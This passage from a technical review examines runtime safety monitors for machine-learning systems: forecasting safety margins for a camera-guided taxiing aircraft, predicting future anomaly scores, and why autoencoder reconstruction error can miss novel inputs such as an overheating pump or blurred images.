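A monitor can also forecast the harm directly, if someone has defined it as a number. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, did this for an aircraft that taxies along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a controller steers it back towards the line. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line, so the safety metric is

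y = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5 m.

A negative value means the aircraft is within the limit, and a value of zero or more is a violation. For example, at 3.8 metres from the line, y is −1.2, so the remaining margin is 1.2 metres.

Once a second, the monitor forecasts y for the next three seconds. Its inputs are recent values of y, the camera network's recent estimates, and fixed facts about the run, such as the time of day and cloud cover. It doesn't use the camera images or the camera network's inner workings, which an outside supplier may keep secret.

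An aircraft has momentum, so its direction of movement matters as well as its position. An alarm set to sound at 4 metres from the line would not yet sound for an aircraft that is 3.8 metres away and drifting outwards at 0.4 metres per second, though it will reach the limit in three seconds. The alarm would sound unnecessarily for an aircraft that is 4.5 metres away but moving back towards the line.

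### Alarms from the pessimistic tail

The monitor forecasts a probability distribution instead of a single value for each of the next three seconds. It describes each distribution by quantiles. The 99.5% quantile, for instance, is the value that y should exceed only once in 200 cases.

A network can learn a quantile from a lopsided penalty. If q is the quantile, y the actual value and ŷ the forecast, the penalty is

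q · (y − ŷ) when the forecast is too low, and
(1 − q) · (ŷ − y) when it is too high.

With q = 0.995, a forecast one metre too low adds 0.995 to the loss, while one a metre too high adds 0.005. Because the penalty for forecasting too low is 199 times as large, the network learns to place this forecast near the worst plausible outcome. With q = 0.5, the two penalties are equal, and the network learns to predict the median.

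The monitor raises an alarm if the chosen quantile reaches zero at any of the three steps. Suppose the median forecasts are −1.0, −0.8 and −0.5 metres, and the 99.5% quantiles are −0.6, −0.1 and +0.3. The monitor would raise an alarm if it used the 99.5% quantile, because the third value is above zero, but not if it used the median.

If the forecast probabilities are accurate, the second alarm sounds whenever the chance of a violation at some step is at least 0.5%, which resembles Martin's ideal alarm. At a probability of exactly 0.5%, there are 199 false alarms for every correct one, so a threshold this low makes sense only if a missed violation is at least 199 times as bad as a false alarm.

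Sharifi and colleagues tested four forecasting networks on 1,996 simulated runs of about 200 seconds each. They tested a second requirement, that the aircraft's heading stay within 5 degrees of the centreline's direction. A third test used recordings of the DAVE-2 steering network in the simulator from SelfOracle's tests, and required the car to stay within 5 metres of the middle of the road. The temporal fusion transformer, a network designed to forecast several steps at once, gave the best alarms in all three tests. The table shows its results at a three-second horizon, in percent.

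| Quantile | Centreline, precision | Centreline, recall | Heading, precision | Heading, recall | Car, precision | Car, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (median) | 99.3 | 98.5 | 80.4 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 62.7 |
| 95% | 96.7 | 99.7 | 51.5 | 81.5 | 71.4 | 91.8 |
| 97.5% | 95.7 | 99.8 | 45.1 | 85.7 | 67.9 | 94.9 |
| 99.5% | 92.4 | 100.0 | 30.8 | 93.2 | 60.5 | 98.5 |

For heading, moving from the median to the 99.5% quantile cut the share of violations missed from 38% to 7%, but about seven in ten alarms were false. The 97.5% quantile did slightly better than the 99.5% on a combined score that gives recall much more weight than precision.

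The heading monitor's test data are the last fifth of each run, about 22 hours of taxiing in total. On average, the monitor raised false alarms during roughly 220 seconds of each hour at the 99.5% quantile and 16 seconds at the median. Many of these seconds are probably consecutive, so there would be fewer separate episodes. A false alarm could stop the aircraft and delay a flight, which is much less serious than leaving the runway but still disruptive at that frequency.

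### Violations that had already begun

The near-perfect centreline results probably overstate how well the monitor predicts. In many runs, the camera network mistook an imaginary line for the centreline, and the aircraft kept taxiing along it, more than 5 metres from the real one. The published error counts imply that about 49,000 forecasts covered a violation. These came from about 1,040 runs with test sections of only about 40 seconds each, so the violations must have filled nearly the whole section in most of these runs. For most of those forecasts, the aircraft was already outside the limit, which made it easy to predict that it would still be outside a second later.

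The heading test is more informative. Its counts imply that about 2,300 forecasts covered a violation across about 440 runs, or roughly five per run. A single three-second violation would produce five such forecasts, three of them made before it began. A large share of these forecasts therefore had to predict a violation before it started, which probably explains part of the lower accuracy. Heading violations were also much rarer, which lowers precision.

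The scores don't measure lead time. An alarm counts as correct if a violation occurs within the next three seconds, even if it comes only one second later. Sharifi and colleagues chose three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over, so a fair test would count only the alarms that gave the person the full three seconds.

They also trained the forecasters on the earlier part of the runs used for testing. A forecaster could therefore have learned from the first 160 seconds of a run that the aircraft was following the wrong line before predicting the last 40 seconds. Accuracy could be lower on new runs.

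All four forecasters were neural networks, so the study doesn't show how much they improve on a simple rule. One such rule would take the aircraft's current distance from the line and add three seconds of travel at its current sideways speed. Another would sound the alarm at 4 metres instead of 5. Both need only the position measurements that the networks already use.

### A longer horizon costs accuracy, and a longer lookback adds little

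In the aircraft tests, Sharifi and colleagues compared horizons of 3 and 12 seconds. For each horizon, they tried lookbacks (the length of past data in the input) of one, three and nine times its length, which gave a range of 3 to 27 seconds for the short horizon and 12 to 108 seconds for the long one.

The best alarms at 12 seconds were less accurate than the best at three seconds. Every network missed more centreline violations at the longer horizon with the 99.5% quantile. The temporal fusion transformer was best at three seconds, and an older network called DeepAR was best at 12. DeepAR forecasts one second at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next, so it takes longer to forecast further ahead. It needed about 10 milliseconds at the 12-second horizon with the middle lookback, and much more with the longest. The other networks needed about 2 milliseconds in every setting.

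Results at different horizons are hard to compare. A 12-second period is more likely to contain a violation than a three-second one, so false alarms become rarer even if the forecasts get no better. This may partly explain why DeepAR's precision rose at the longer horizon. Sharifi and colleagues avoided horizons above 12 seconds in the main tests because so many periods would have contained a violation that the comparison would have been misleading.

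A longer lookback usually made little difference. The clearest exception was the heading test with a three-second horizon, where no network forecast well from only three seconds of past data. The temporal fusion transformer improved with longer lookbacks in that test, and Sharifi and colleagues recommend 27 seconds if the computer has enough memory. Unlike a fitted parabola, a trained network can learn to give old readings little weight.

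### Novelty or harm as the target

Forecasting the safety metric is more useful than forecasting novelty because the metric concerns the harm itself. Sharifi and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance, so the mistake does no damage. A novelty monitor may raise an alarm at the unfamiliar carriage, while a monitor that forecasts the distance between the two vehicles would have no reason to.

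ODiSAR's ship test has the same problem. Its 18-knot wind was out-of-distribution because the model had learned from calmer conditions, but such wind is ordinary for a ferry. The tests did not include a collision, a grounding or any other harm. The alarm is a useful sign that the ship's motion forecasts may have become unreliable, but it doesn't show that the ship is in danger.

Forecasting a safety metric has much stricter requirements, however. Someone has to set the limit in advance, and the machine has to measure its distance from that limit while it runs. In the aircraft test, this measurement had to be independent of the camera. When the aircraft followed an imaginary line, the camera network could have estimated a distance close to zero while the true distance was over 5 metres, and a monitor that relied on that estimate would have missed the error.

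It also needs many recorded violations. Over half of the 1,996 runs had a centreline violation in the test section alone, and the whole set totals about 111 hours of simulated taxiing. The car data came to less than an hour, and the alarms had lower precision and recall than in the centreline test at every quantile above the median. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that a large and varied set of violations is crucial for accurate alarms. ODiSAR's model, by contrast, learns from normal operation and needs disturbances only for testing.

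A safety metric covers only the danger it describes. An aircraft that stays 2 metres from the centreline meets the requirement even if a baggage cart is parked in front of it. The designer can add a metric for the distance to obstacles, but only after thinking of that danger. A novelty monitor may respond to a cart that nobody foresaw, provided its input includes the camera images. ODiSAR's input does not include them, so it would respond to the cart only once the machine's movements changed.

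The forecaster is also a neural network, so its forecasts may fail in conditions missing from its training data. In the aircraft simulations, the weather stayed constant during each run. If fog rolled in while a real aircraft was taxiing, the forecaster might underestimate how far the camera network's errors would take the aircraft off course. A designer could use a novelty monitor to check for such conditions, much as Richter and Roy's robot used an autoencoder to decide when to trust its collision predictor. An alarm would mean that the margin forecast was unreliable, and the aircraft could slow down until a pilot took over.

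## Forecasting future anomaly scores from past ones

*Long-Term Outlier Prediction Through Outlier Score Modeling* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for forecasting the anomaly score itself, whereas the monitors in the previous section forecast a machine's readings or its distance from a limit. One model scores each past reading, and a second learns how the scores follow one another and predicts later ones. Maguire and colleagues also forecast a score, but they fitted a parabola to only the last 15 values. A model trained on hundreds of past scores can also learn a repeating pattern.

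### Why a forecast of the readings gives no future score

The first model predicts each reading x_t from the readings before it. If g_t is the prediction, the anomaly score is the size of the miss:

α_t = |x_t − g_t|.

If the model predicts 20 °C and the sensor shows 31 °C, the score is 11. For a future moment, there is no sensor reading to put into the formula. Using the forecast g_t in its place would compare g_t with itself, so the score would be zero at every future step. The forecast describes what normally happens next, so it can't be used to predict when it will be wrong.

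ODiSAR avoids this problem by scoring how unfamiliar the forecast looks. However, the forecast can be expected to look unusual only after a disturbance has reached the input, as in ODiSAR's ship test.

Aoki and colleagues instead assume that anomalies follow a pattern in time, even if their sizes are unpredictable. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the first model on the first half of the recorded data.
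2. Run it on the second half, which was not part of its training data, and record the scores.
3. Train the second model to predict the next score from a window of preceding scores.
4. To look further ahead, feed each predicted score back into the second model as if it were a real one, and repeat.

Both models in their tests are small LSTMs, but any detector that produces a score could serve as the first, including an autoencoder.

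### A 40-step window for a 50-step pattern

The simplest test used a sine wave of 1,500 points, with random noise added at every 50th step to create anomalies. Aoki and colleagues trained the first model on the first 500 points and the second on the next 500. The second model then predicted the last 500 scores without receiving any more data. They evaluated the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on which random guessing scores 0.5.

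The AUC was 1.00 with a window of 50 scores, 0.44 with 40, and 1.00 with 100. The test stretch contains only about ten anomalies, so 0.44 is indistinguishable from guessing.

If anomalies occur at steps 0 and 50, a 50-score window for predicting step 50 covers steps 0 to 49 and just includes the previous anomaly. A 40-score window covers steps 10 to 49, which are all normal. The 40-score window contains only normal scores for every prediction from step 41 to step 50, so the model can't predict which of these steps will be anomalous.

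An empty window still contains some information, because it means an anomaly is due within ten steps. An ideal model that received the true scores at every step could use this to reach an AUC of about 0.91. But in the test, the model had to work from its own predictions. Once these no longer contained a clear peak, it could probably no longer determine its position in the cycle.

The window therefore has to span the pattern, which can require a lot of computation. For a car's camera at 20 frames a second, a pattern that repeats daily, such as low sun on the same commute, spans 1.7 million frames. Averaging the scores over each minute would reduce that to 1,440 values. A designer could also add the time since the last anomaly as an input to the model, which would make the long window unnecessary for a simple cycle.

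Aoki and colleagues also got an AUC of 1.00 on hourly temperatures from Beijing, but these anomalies were artificial too, injected exactly 50 hours apart. Real intervals vary, and if each varied independently with a standard deviation of three hours, the timing of the tenth anomaly would have a standard deviation of about nine and a half hours. A forecast of the exact hour would then be of little use.

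Such forecasts may be more useful for filtering out predictable errors than for early warning. For example, a delivery robot might pass the same glass door on every lap, and its autoencoder might always reconstruct the door badly. The second model could learn to predict this peak in error. The monitor could then subtract the predicted peak from the actual error and raise an alarm only for what is left.

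### One anomaly that triggers another

Aoki and colleagues ran a second test in which the disturbances had no regular cycle. They added noise to one variable at 30 random moments, and to another variable ten steps after each. They ran the test on a pair of artificial waves and on Beijing's temperature and pressure, with temperature disturbed first. The table shows the AUC for forecasts k steps ahead.

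| Series | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 11 | k = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, triggered variable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Artificial, triggering variable | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Beijing, pressure (triggered) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Beijing, temperature (triggering) | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The triggered anomalies are predictable only up to ten steps ahead, because at 11 steps the trigger has not happened yet. The triggering anomalies are random, so no model could predict them or extend this limit. The AUC for the triggering anomalies is slightly below 0.5 at short horizons. Aoki and colleagues suggest that this is because the score stays high for a while after each anomaly, which leads the model to wrongly predict another.

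A forecast with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when anomalies are rare. In the Beijing data, about 1% of the hours have an injected pressure anomaly. If the predicted scores for normal and anomalous hours follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.96, a threshold that catches 80% of the anomalies also flags about 5% of normal hours. That is more than one false alarm a day, and only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

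### Comparing a raw forecast with a cleaned one

RED-F needs no pattern of past anomalies. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RED-F*, designed it to detect precursors, meaning faint disturbances that appear before an anomaly. A forecaster trained on normal data tends to ignore such signs and predict a return to normal. RED-F therefore makes two forecasts and compares them:

1. **Clean the input.** A reconstruction network takes the last 192 readings from every sensor, converts them into frequencies, and rebuilds them. It has learned from data assumed to be normal, so its output should leave out the precursor.
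2. **Forecast twice.** One forecasting network predicts the next 32 to 128 readings from the raw series, then does the same from the cleaned series.
3. **Score the difference.** The anomaly score for each future step is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, averaged over the sensors.

Training makes the two forecasts more similar on normal data, so a large difference between them should indicate something unusual. Extra modules predict more distant readings and are meant to make the forecaster more responsive to early changes.

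Suppose a pump normally runs at 60 °C and has warmed by 0.1 °C per reading over the last ten readings. The raw series ends at 61 °C, while the cleaned series stays at 60 °C. If the forecaster continues each trend for 32 readings, it predicts 64.2 °C from the raw series and 60 °C from the cleaned one, so the difference grows from 1 °C to 4.2 °C.

RED-F compares a forecast from the raw series with one from the cleaned series, which is closely related to extrapolating the reconstruction error. For a linear forecaster, the difference between the two forecasts depends only on the difference between the two series, which is the reconstruction error before squaring. RED-F's network isn't linear, but it too can magnify noise along with the precursor. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the current reconstruction error alone would have predicted the anomalies just as well.

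The experiments compared RED-F with ten combinations of a forecaster and a detector, and with FCM. FCM forecasts the next readings, appends them to the recent ones, and measures a network's error in reconstructing the combined sequence. The table gives the affiliation F1 score, averaged over four forecast horizons.

| Dataset | Source | RED-F | FCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | Mars rover | 0.68 | 0.68 |
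| PSM | Application servers | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SMD | Server machines | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GECCO | Water treatment | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| CICIDS | Network traffic with attacks | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Genesis | Industrial machinery | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.67 |

RED-F had the best result in 22 of the 24 combinations of dataset and horizon. But affiliation F1 gives credit even for alarms that are only close to an anomaly, and a monitor that flags every step scores about 0.67. FCM's average is no better than that, and RED-F's is only moderately better. On CICIDS, RED-F scored slightly lower than a monitor that flags every step would.

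Chen and colleagues also set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the pooled validation and test scores. A monitor in live use couldn't do this because it wouldn't yet have its future scores.

### Leaving out the unpredictable anomalies

Chen and colleagues regard purely abrupt anomalies as unpredictable, so they chose datasets they judged suitable for prediction, in which gradual changes precede the anomalies. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method can use precursors. But the resulting accuracy applies to systems whose anomalies usually have precursors, and it is weak evidence of how many anomalies the method would predict elsewhere.

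Suppose a monitor predicts 70% of failures that have precursors and raises 40 false alarms a year. If all of a plant's 100 yearly failures have precursors, the monitor predicts 70 of them, and 64% of its alarms are correct. If 40 of the failures are abrupt and have no precursors, it predicts only 42. It still raises 40 false alarms, so the share of correct alarms falls to 51%.

It is also hard to tell which datasets contain anomalies with precursors. RED-F's illustrations of precursors come from SMD, yet Olmos and Hasan describe SMD's anomalies as abrupt and lacking clear precursors. Both could be right about different anomalies, since SMD contains 327 of them across 28 machines. Olmos and Hasan suggest that future studies sort anomalies by how forecastable they are, which would let readers see the accuracy for each kind.

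RED-F did less well in a later comparison. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *JAPE*, tested it on five datasets, including MSL, PSM and SMD, and counted an alarm as correct only if it identified the exact anomalous step. RED-F's average F1 was about 26% at horizons of 50, 100 and 200 steps.

Flagging every step as anomalous gives an F1 of 2r/(1 + r), where r is the share of steps that are anomalous. This comes to 19.1% on MSL and 43.5% on PSM, exactly RED-F's F1 at a forecast horizon of 50 steps. On Exathlon, a dataset from a large computing platform, RED-F reached 40%, against 23% for flagging every step. On MSL and PSM, RED-F's anomaly scores ranked anomalous steps above normal ones somewhat better than chance, so a better threshold might have raised its F1 there. On SMD, this ranking got much worse at a longer horizon, with the area under the precision–recall curve falling from about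 34% at 50 steps to 9% at 100.

Even these figures may overstate how well RED-F predicts the start of an anomaly, because its input may already be anomalous. Olmos and Hasan acknowledge the same possibility for their own method. By Wei and colleagues' counts, the 72 anomalies in PSM last 339 steps on average. If a monitor makes 32-step forecasts at regular intervals, at most about 5% of its forecasts for anomalous steps use an input that ends before the anomaly begins.

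JAPE, proposed by Wei and colleagues, had a much higher average F1 of 63%. It forecasts both the readings and how the sensors influence one another, but it also learns from a small number of labelled anomalies. Other methods trained on real labels averaged between 42% and 54%. Labels help most when future anomalies resemble past ones, so this advantage may not carry over to a new kind of anomaly.

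### Which first encounters can be predicted

A high score can be predicted only if something in the earlier data is related to it. Similar anomalies may have occurred before, at regular intervals or after the same trigger, or a precursor may have appeared. The score may also already be drifting upwards, as it does when fog thickens or a bearing wears, and then extrapolating the rise is enough. Without any of these, the best forecast is the usual score, and the alarm cannot sound until the score rises.

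Most of what Aoki and colleagues demonstrated does not apply to a first encounter with something new, because there are no earlier occurrences to learn from. Their regular anomalies were predictable because earlier ones had occurred at the same interval. In the two-variable test, the temperature disturbance is a real precursor of the pressure disturbance, but the model had to learn the connection from earlier pairs. It would have had no basis for predicting the pressure disturbance the first time.

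RED-F is better suited to novel situations because it learns only from normal data. It can respond to a precursor that was absent from its training data, provided the precursor itself looks unusual. But it can't learn from normal data what the precursor will lead to, so it relies on the assumption that a small deviation now means a larger one later.

A deviation from normal often fades. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVOLVE* that similar histories can end in a return to normal, a gradual decline or an abrupt failure. Their method generates several possible futures and uses how much they differ as the anomaly score. This is a sensible way to express uncertainty, but it can't remove it. If only one in five disturbances of a certain kind leads to a failure, and nothing in the data distinguishes those that do, four out of five alarms for that kind of disturbance will be false.

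Even after a failure, it can be hard to tell whether an earlier anomaly was a precursor. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (2026) concerns SuperKEKB, a particle collider in Japan that sometimes loses its beam without warning. The study counts an alarm as an early detection if the unusual oscillation continues until the beam is lost, and as false if the beam first settles down for an extended period. The distinction is often unclear because the recordings cover only about 100 turns of the beam, roughly a millisecond, before each emergency stop. A different rule would change the average lead time and the number of false alarms.

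A precursor is more dependable when there is a physical reason for the delay. Disturbances in the solar wind pass spacecraft stationed between the Sun and the Earth before they reach the Earth. *PISCES* (2026) applies an autoencoder to solar-wind data and compares its alarms with sudden jumps in the Earth's magnetic field. Among the jumps it matched, the median warning was 24 to 28 minutes. Untrained networks gave 11 to 12 minutes, but they matched different jumps from the trained ones, so training may not explain the whole difference. The delay makes early warning possible even for an unusual storm, but only about one alarm episode in 13 matched a jump, so the monitor still needs a way to separate the disturbances that matter from those that don't.

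### How far ahead the warnings come

As in the aircraft tests, the accuracy scores in these studies don't measure lead time. For example, *SC-JEPA* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether the next window of readings will contain an anomaly, but not when in that window it will start.

An average lead time can be misleading too. *AIGS* (2026) averages lead time over the anomalies that a monitor predicted, and notes that missed anomalies don't lower the average. A monitor that predicts one of 100 anomalies ten steps ahead therefore scores higher than one that predicts 90 of them nine steps ahead. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests warnings of failure in AI agents, a simple anomaly score had the opposite problem. It caught every failure on three benchmarks, but with very little lead time.

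*BATON* (2026) reports the share of events predicted at a fixed number of false alarms per hour and at several lead times, which a designer needs to know. Its events are transfers of control between a driver and an automated driving system, so they aren't necessarily novel situations. In the easiest of three tests, at one false alarm per hour, a model predicted 28% of the transfers. It predicted 24% at least two seconds ahead and 12% at least three seconds ahead. In the other two tests, the best models predicted only 7% and 2% at the same false-alarm rate.

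For failing graphics processors, *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) also limits the number of alerts. Most detectors had a median lead of zero, so the first alert came at or after the onset in at least half of the events. The best detector had an average lead of seven windows but a median of 1.5, because a few long warnings accounted for much of the average.

Long lead times are most plausible for gradual wear, but even there, reported lead times need checking. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-examined a reported median warning of 190 minutes for bearings run to failure. The monitor had treated the first 20% of each bearing's life as normal, which requires already knowing when the bearing failed. Fifteen of the 17 alarms came within a minute after that period ended, so the lead time mostly measured how much longer the bearing lasted.

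The audit then used a normal period of fixed length, as an operator could. The learned anomaly score now gave a useful warning for six of nine bearings, with a median lead time of 1.5 minutes. A classical method gave useful warnings for all nine, with a median lead time of 74 minutes, and its score rose much more steadily as the bearings wore out.

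## Novel inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs well

Averaging, accumulating or forecasting reconstruction error can give early warning only if the error changes when the situation does, and sometimes it doesn't. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder can reconstruct some inputs almost perfectly even though they lie far from its training data. If a machine's data drifts slowly towards such inputs, the error has no trend for a monitor to detect.

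### A pump at 200 °C with no error

Suppose a pump has two temperature sensors that normally agree to within a degree or two, at anything from 50 to 70 °C. The readings lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. A linear autoencoder with a code of one number learns to store the average of the two readings and output it for both sensors.

Readings of 60 and 62 °C from a healthy pump give a code of 61 and a reconstruction of 61 and 61, so the mean squared error is 1. If a dangerously hot pump gives two readings of 200 °C, the code is 200 and the error is zero, so it scores as more normal than the healthy pump.

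The same thing happens with any number of sensors. After training on data centred on zero, a linear autoencoder with d numbers in its code keeps the d directions in which the data vary most. If the columns of a matrix V are these directions, the reconstruction of an input x is x·V·Vᵀ. Now take any input a = c·Vᵀ, which is a combination of the kept directions with weights c. Since Vᵀ·V is the identity matrix,

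a·V·Vᵀ = c·Vᵀ·V·Vᵀ = c·Vᵀ = a,

and the error is exactly zero. The weights can be as large as we like, so a can be any distance from the training data. Bouman and Heskes base this proof on work that Bourlard and Kamp published in 1988.

### Nonlinear networks can fail too

Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, the set of units with nonzero output may stop changing. The network then behaves like a linear one, so the argument above applies, at least approximately.

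Bouman and Heskes tested autoencoders that compressed artificial data points from two values to one. With ReLU units and a single cluster of 100 points, they found a region well outside the cluster where reconstruction was near-perfect, with lower error than in much of the cluster itself. With points scattered around a parabola, such regions were even larger.

Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, which makes points far from the training data hard to reconstruct. But when the training data formed two clusters, the sigmoid network's error in a strip between them was lower than for many normal points.

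They also trained an autoencoder with a code of two numbers on images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They decoded points from across the code space into artificial images, then measured the autoencoder's error in reconstructing each one. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. (These must be sums over pixels, since a mean over pixels between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1.) Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the error on real digits was at least 1.61.

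Bouman and Heskes deliberately searched for these images, so their results don't show how often a camera would encounter one. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights, and sometimes disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes advise searching for such images before relying on an autoencoder, although finding none can't prove that none exist.

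*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with real digits as the anomalies, and reconstruction error still reached an AUROC of 0.87. In a version with a larger code, the 1s had small errors, presumably because a 1 shares its strokes with the familiar digits.

### A drift that leaves the error flat

If the pump's bearings start to fail and both sensors warm by 1 °C per hour, the reconstruction error stays at the level of the sensor noise. A moving average of the error is flat, and CUSUM has no excess to accumulate. A line or parabola fitted to the error is also flat, apart from noise, so extrapolating it further ahead doesn't predict a rise. Tuning these methods can't help, because the reconstruction error contains no information about the warming.

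A drift that is only roughly in line with the kept direction delays the alarm instead of preventing it. If the readings move a distance t at an angle θ to the line, the mean squared error grows to

(t · sin θ)² / 2.

At an angle of 5 degrees, the readings must move about 11 times as far as at a right angle to produce the same error.

A linear autoencoder keeps the directions that vary most in normal operation, such as load, temperature or daylight. Real drifts aren't random, and a fault may well push a machine beyond its normal range in one of these directions, where the autoencoder would still reconstruct the input well. Drift in a random direction would seldom cause this problem. An autoencoder that compresses 784 pixels to 50 numbers keeps 50 of 784 directions, so on average only 6% of a random movement (measured by its square) would not add to the reconstruction error.

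The error can also rise and then fall again. Suppose a machine normally runs either idle or at full load, and a fault slowly moves it from one of these states into the gap between them. If the gap contains a strip of low error, like the one in the two-cluster test, the error drops as the machine enters the strip. A forecast would then predict a return to normal, although the machine is in a state it has never been in before.

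### Detail raises the error and blur lowers it

The opposite failure occurs when harmless scenery is hard to reconstruct. *AEROBLADE* (2024) measured reconstruction error with the autoencoders of image generators. Plain areas of an image had lower errors than complex ones, and the error in real images tended to rise with complexity, measured by the size of the compressed image file.

When a car leaves open fields and enters a town, the scene becomes more complex, so the reconstruction error may rise steadily for several seconds, much as it would when an obstacle approaches. A designer could estimate the normal error for each level of complexity and track only the error above it. However, an unfamiliar obstacle also adds detail, so this correction would remove part of the signal that the obstacle produces.

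Loss of detail lowers reconstruction error. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Under the strongest blur, its mean squared error fell to about a ninth of the value for clean images. Over seven blur tests, the AUROC was 0.13, so the blurred images usually scored as more normal than the sharp ones.

If a camera with such a monitor slowly goes out of focus, the reconstruction error falls even as the danger grows. Adding a lower threshold to the upper one would catch this, but it would also cause more false alarms on blank walls and empty skies. Fog also removes detail, so its effect on the error may depend on the autoencoder.

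### Measuring distance in the code

The hot pump is easy to recognise from its code. If the normal codes average 60 with a standard deviation of 4, a code of 200 is 35 standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance extends this measure to codes of several numbers and allows for correlations between them. In 2018, *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* proposed adding it to the reconstruction error:

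novelty = α · (distance of the code from the average training code) + β · (reconstruction error).

The weights α and β put the two parts on the same scale. In the test, each autoencoder was trained on one handwritten digit, and the other nine were treated as novel. With the code size that worked best for reconstruction error, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91 for 3s but fell from 0.92 to 0.80 for 5s.

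Code distance also suits forecasting. If the pump warms by 1 °C per hour from 60 °C, its code distance rises by a constant 0.25 per hour and reaches a threshold of 4 after 16 hours. A line fitted to the first few hours of data could predict that crossing well in advance.

But the measure fails when the training data form several groups. If the codes for the digit 0 cluster around −3 and those for the digit 1 around +3, the average code is 0, so a mixture of the two digits with a code of 0 looks normal. A density estimate could detect the gap between the clusters. However, the encoder can map very different inputs to the same code, so Bouman and Heskes doubt that any distance or density in the code is always reliable. Reconstruction error is still needed to detect novel inputs whose codes look normal.

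### Smaller codes and other targets

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to compress the code so tightly that familiar inputs fill the available space. A novel input must then either share a code with a familiar one, and so be reconstructed badly, or fall visibly outside the space.

Such a small code can't hold every detail of a photograph, so Zhou's autoencoder rebuilds the features that an image classifier computes from it. At first this made detection much worse. With 100 classes of small photographs as the familiar data and crops from another collection as the novel data, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.37. The classifier produces smaller feature values for unfamiliar images, and a small vector leaves less to get wrong. Dividing the error by the length of the original vector f solved this:

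‖f − f̂‖ / ‖f‖,

where f̂ is the reconstruction. A vector of length 10 with an error of 2 now scores 0.2, and a vector of length 1 with an error of 0.8 scores 0.8. The AUROC rose to 0.986, and to 0.994 with the complete method. The results were less good with a classifier that gave less confident answers, and the method needs a classifier trained on labelled images in the first place.

With compression alone, a very small code can also worsen detection, because it loses normal variation and so raises the error on familiar inputs. In the 2018 tests with 0s as the familiar digit, the AUROC of reconstruction error was 0.95 with a code of two numbers, 0.99 with eight and 0.85 with 128.

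Rausch and colleagues tried to detect changes of meaning. They left 2s, 3s and 5s out of the training data, and their original autoencoder missed 83 of 100 such digits. A new design with a code of seven numbers, one for each familiar digit, missed 8 and raised false alarms on 8 of 100 familiar digits. They then gave both the original image and its reconstruction to a digit classifier and treated the image as novel if the classifier labelled the two differently. This caught all 100 unknown digits but raised false alarms on 20 of the 100 familiar ones.

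At 20 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 20% would mean four false alarms every second. The answer is also only yes or no, so a monitor would have to average it over many frames to show a trend. For a car, a designer could instead get a continuous score by comparing the steering angles that the network gives for the original image and for the reconstruction.

Yamaç and colleagues kept the reconstruction error but changed the training. They distorted normal images and trained the network to return the clean versions, penalizing output that stayed too close to the distorted ones. The strongest blur now raised the error about twentyfold, and the AUROC over the blur tests was 0.89. The training included artificial blur but no rain or underwater images, for which the AUROC was 0.95 and 0.97.

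Any method that tracks reconstruction error could use this network unchanged. However, the training guarantees high errors only near the distortions it included, so it might not help with the pump, whose readings at 200 °C are far from any slightly altered normal reading.

### Eight detectors on a simulated lander

Another remedy is to measure how much several models disagree, as Grewal and colleagues did in their tests with ensembles of steering networks. Bouman and Heskes' results give a reason to try this with autoencoders. If a region of low error depends on the random starting weights, a second network may reconstruct the same input badly. But linear autoencoders trained on the same data all learn the same directions, so they would all have the same error on the hot pump.

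*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared ensemble disagreement with reconstruction error and six other scores. A trained network landed a simulated spacecraft using eight readings, such as height, speed and tilt. Each detector learned from 30 normal runs. The tests then covered nine kinds of fault, each in 20 runs of up to 500 steps, with the fault beginning at step 166.

Every score after the start of a fault was compared with the score at the same step of a normal run, because some scores rise during an ordinary landing. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when the comparison didn't account for this rise and 0.54 when it did.

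The table shows averages over the nine faults. The third column gives the share of normal steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a window of readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
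| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence of trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
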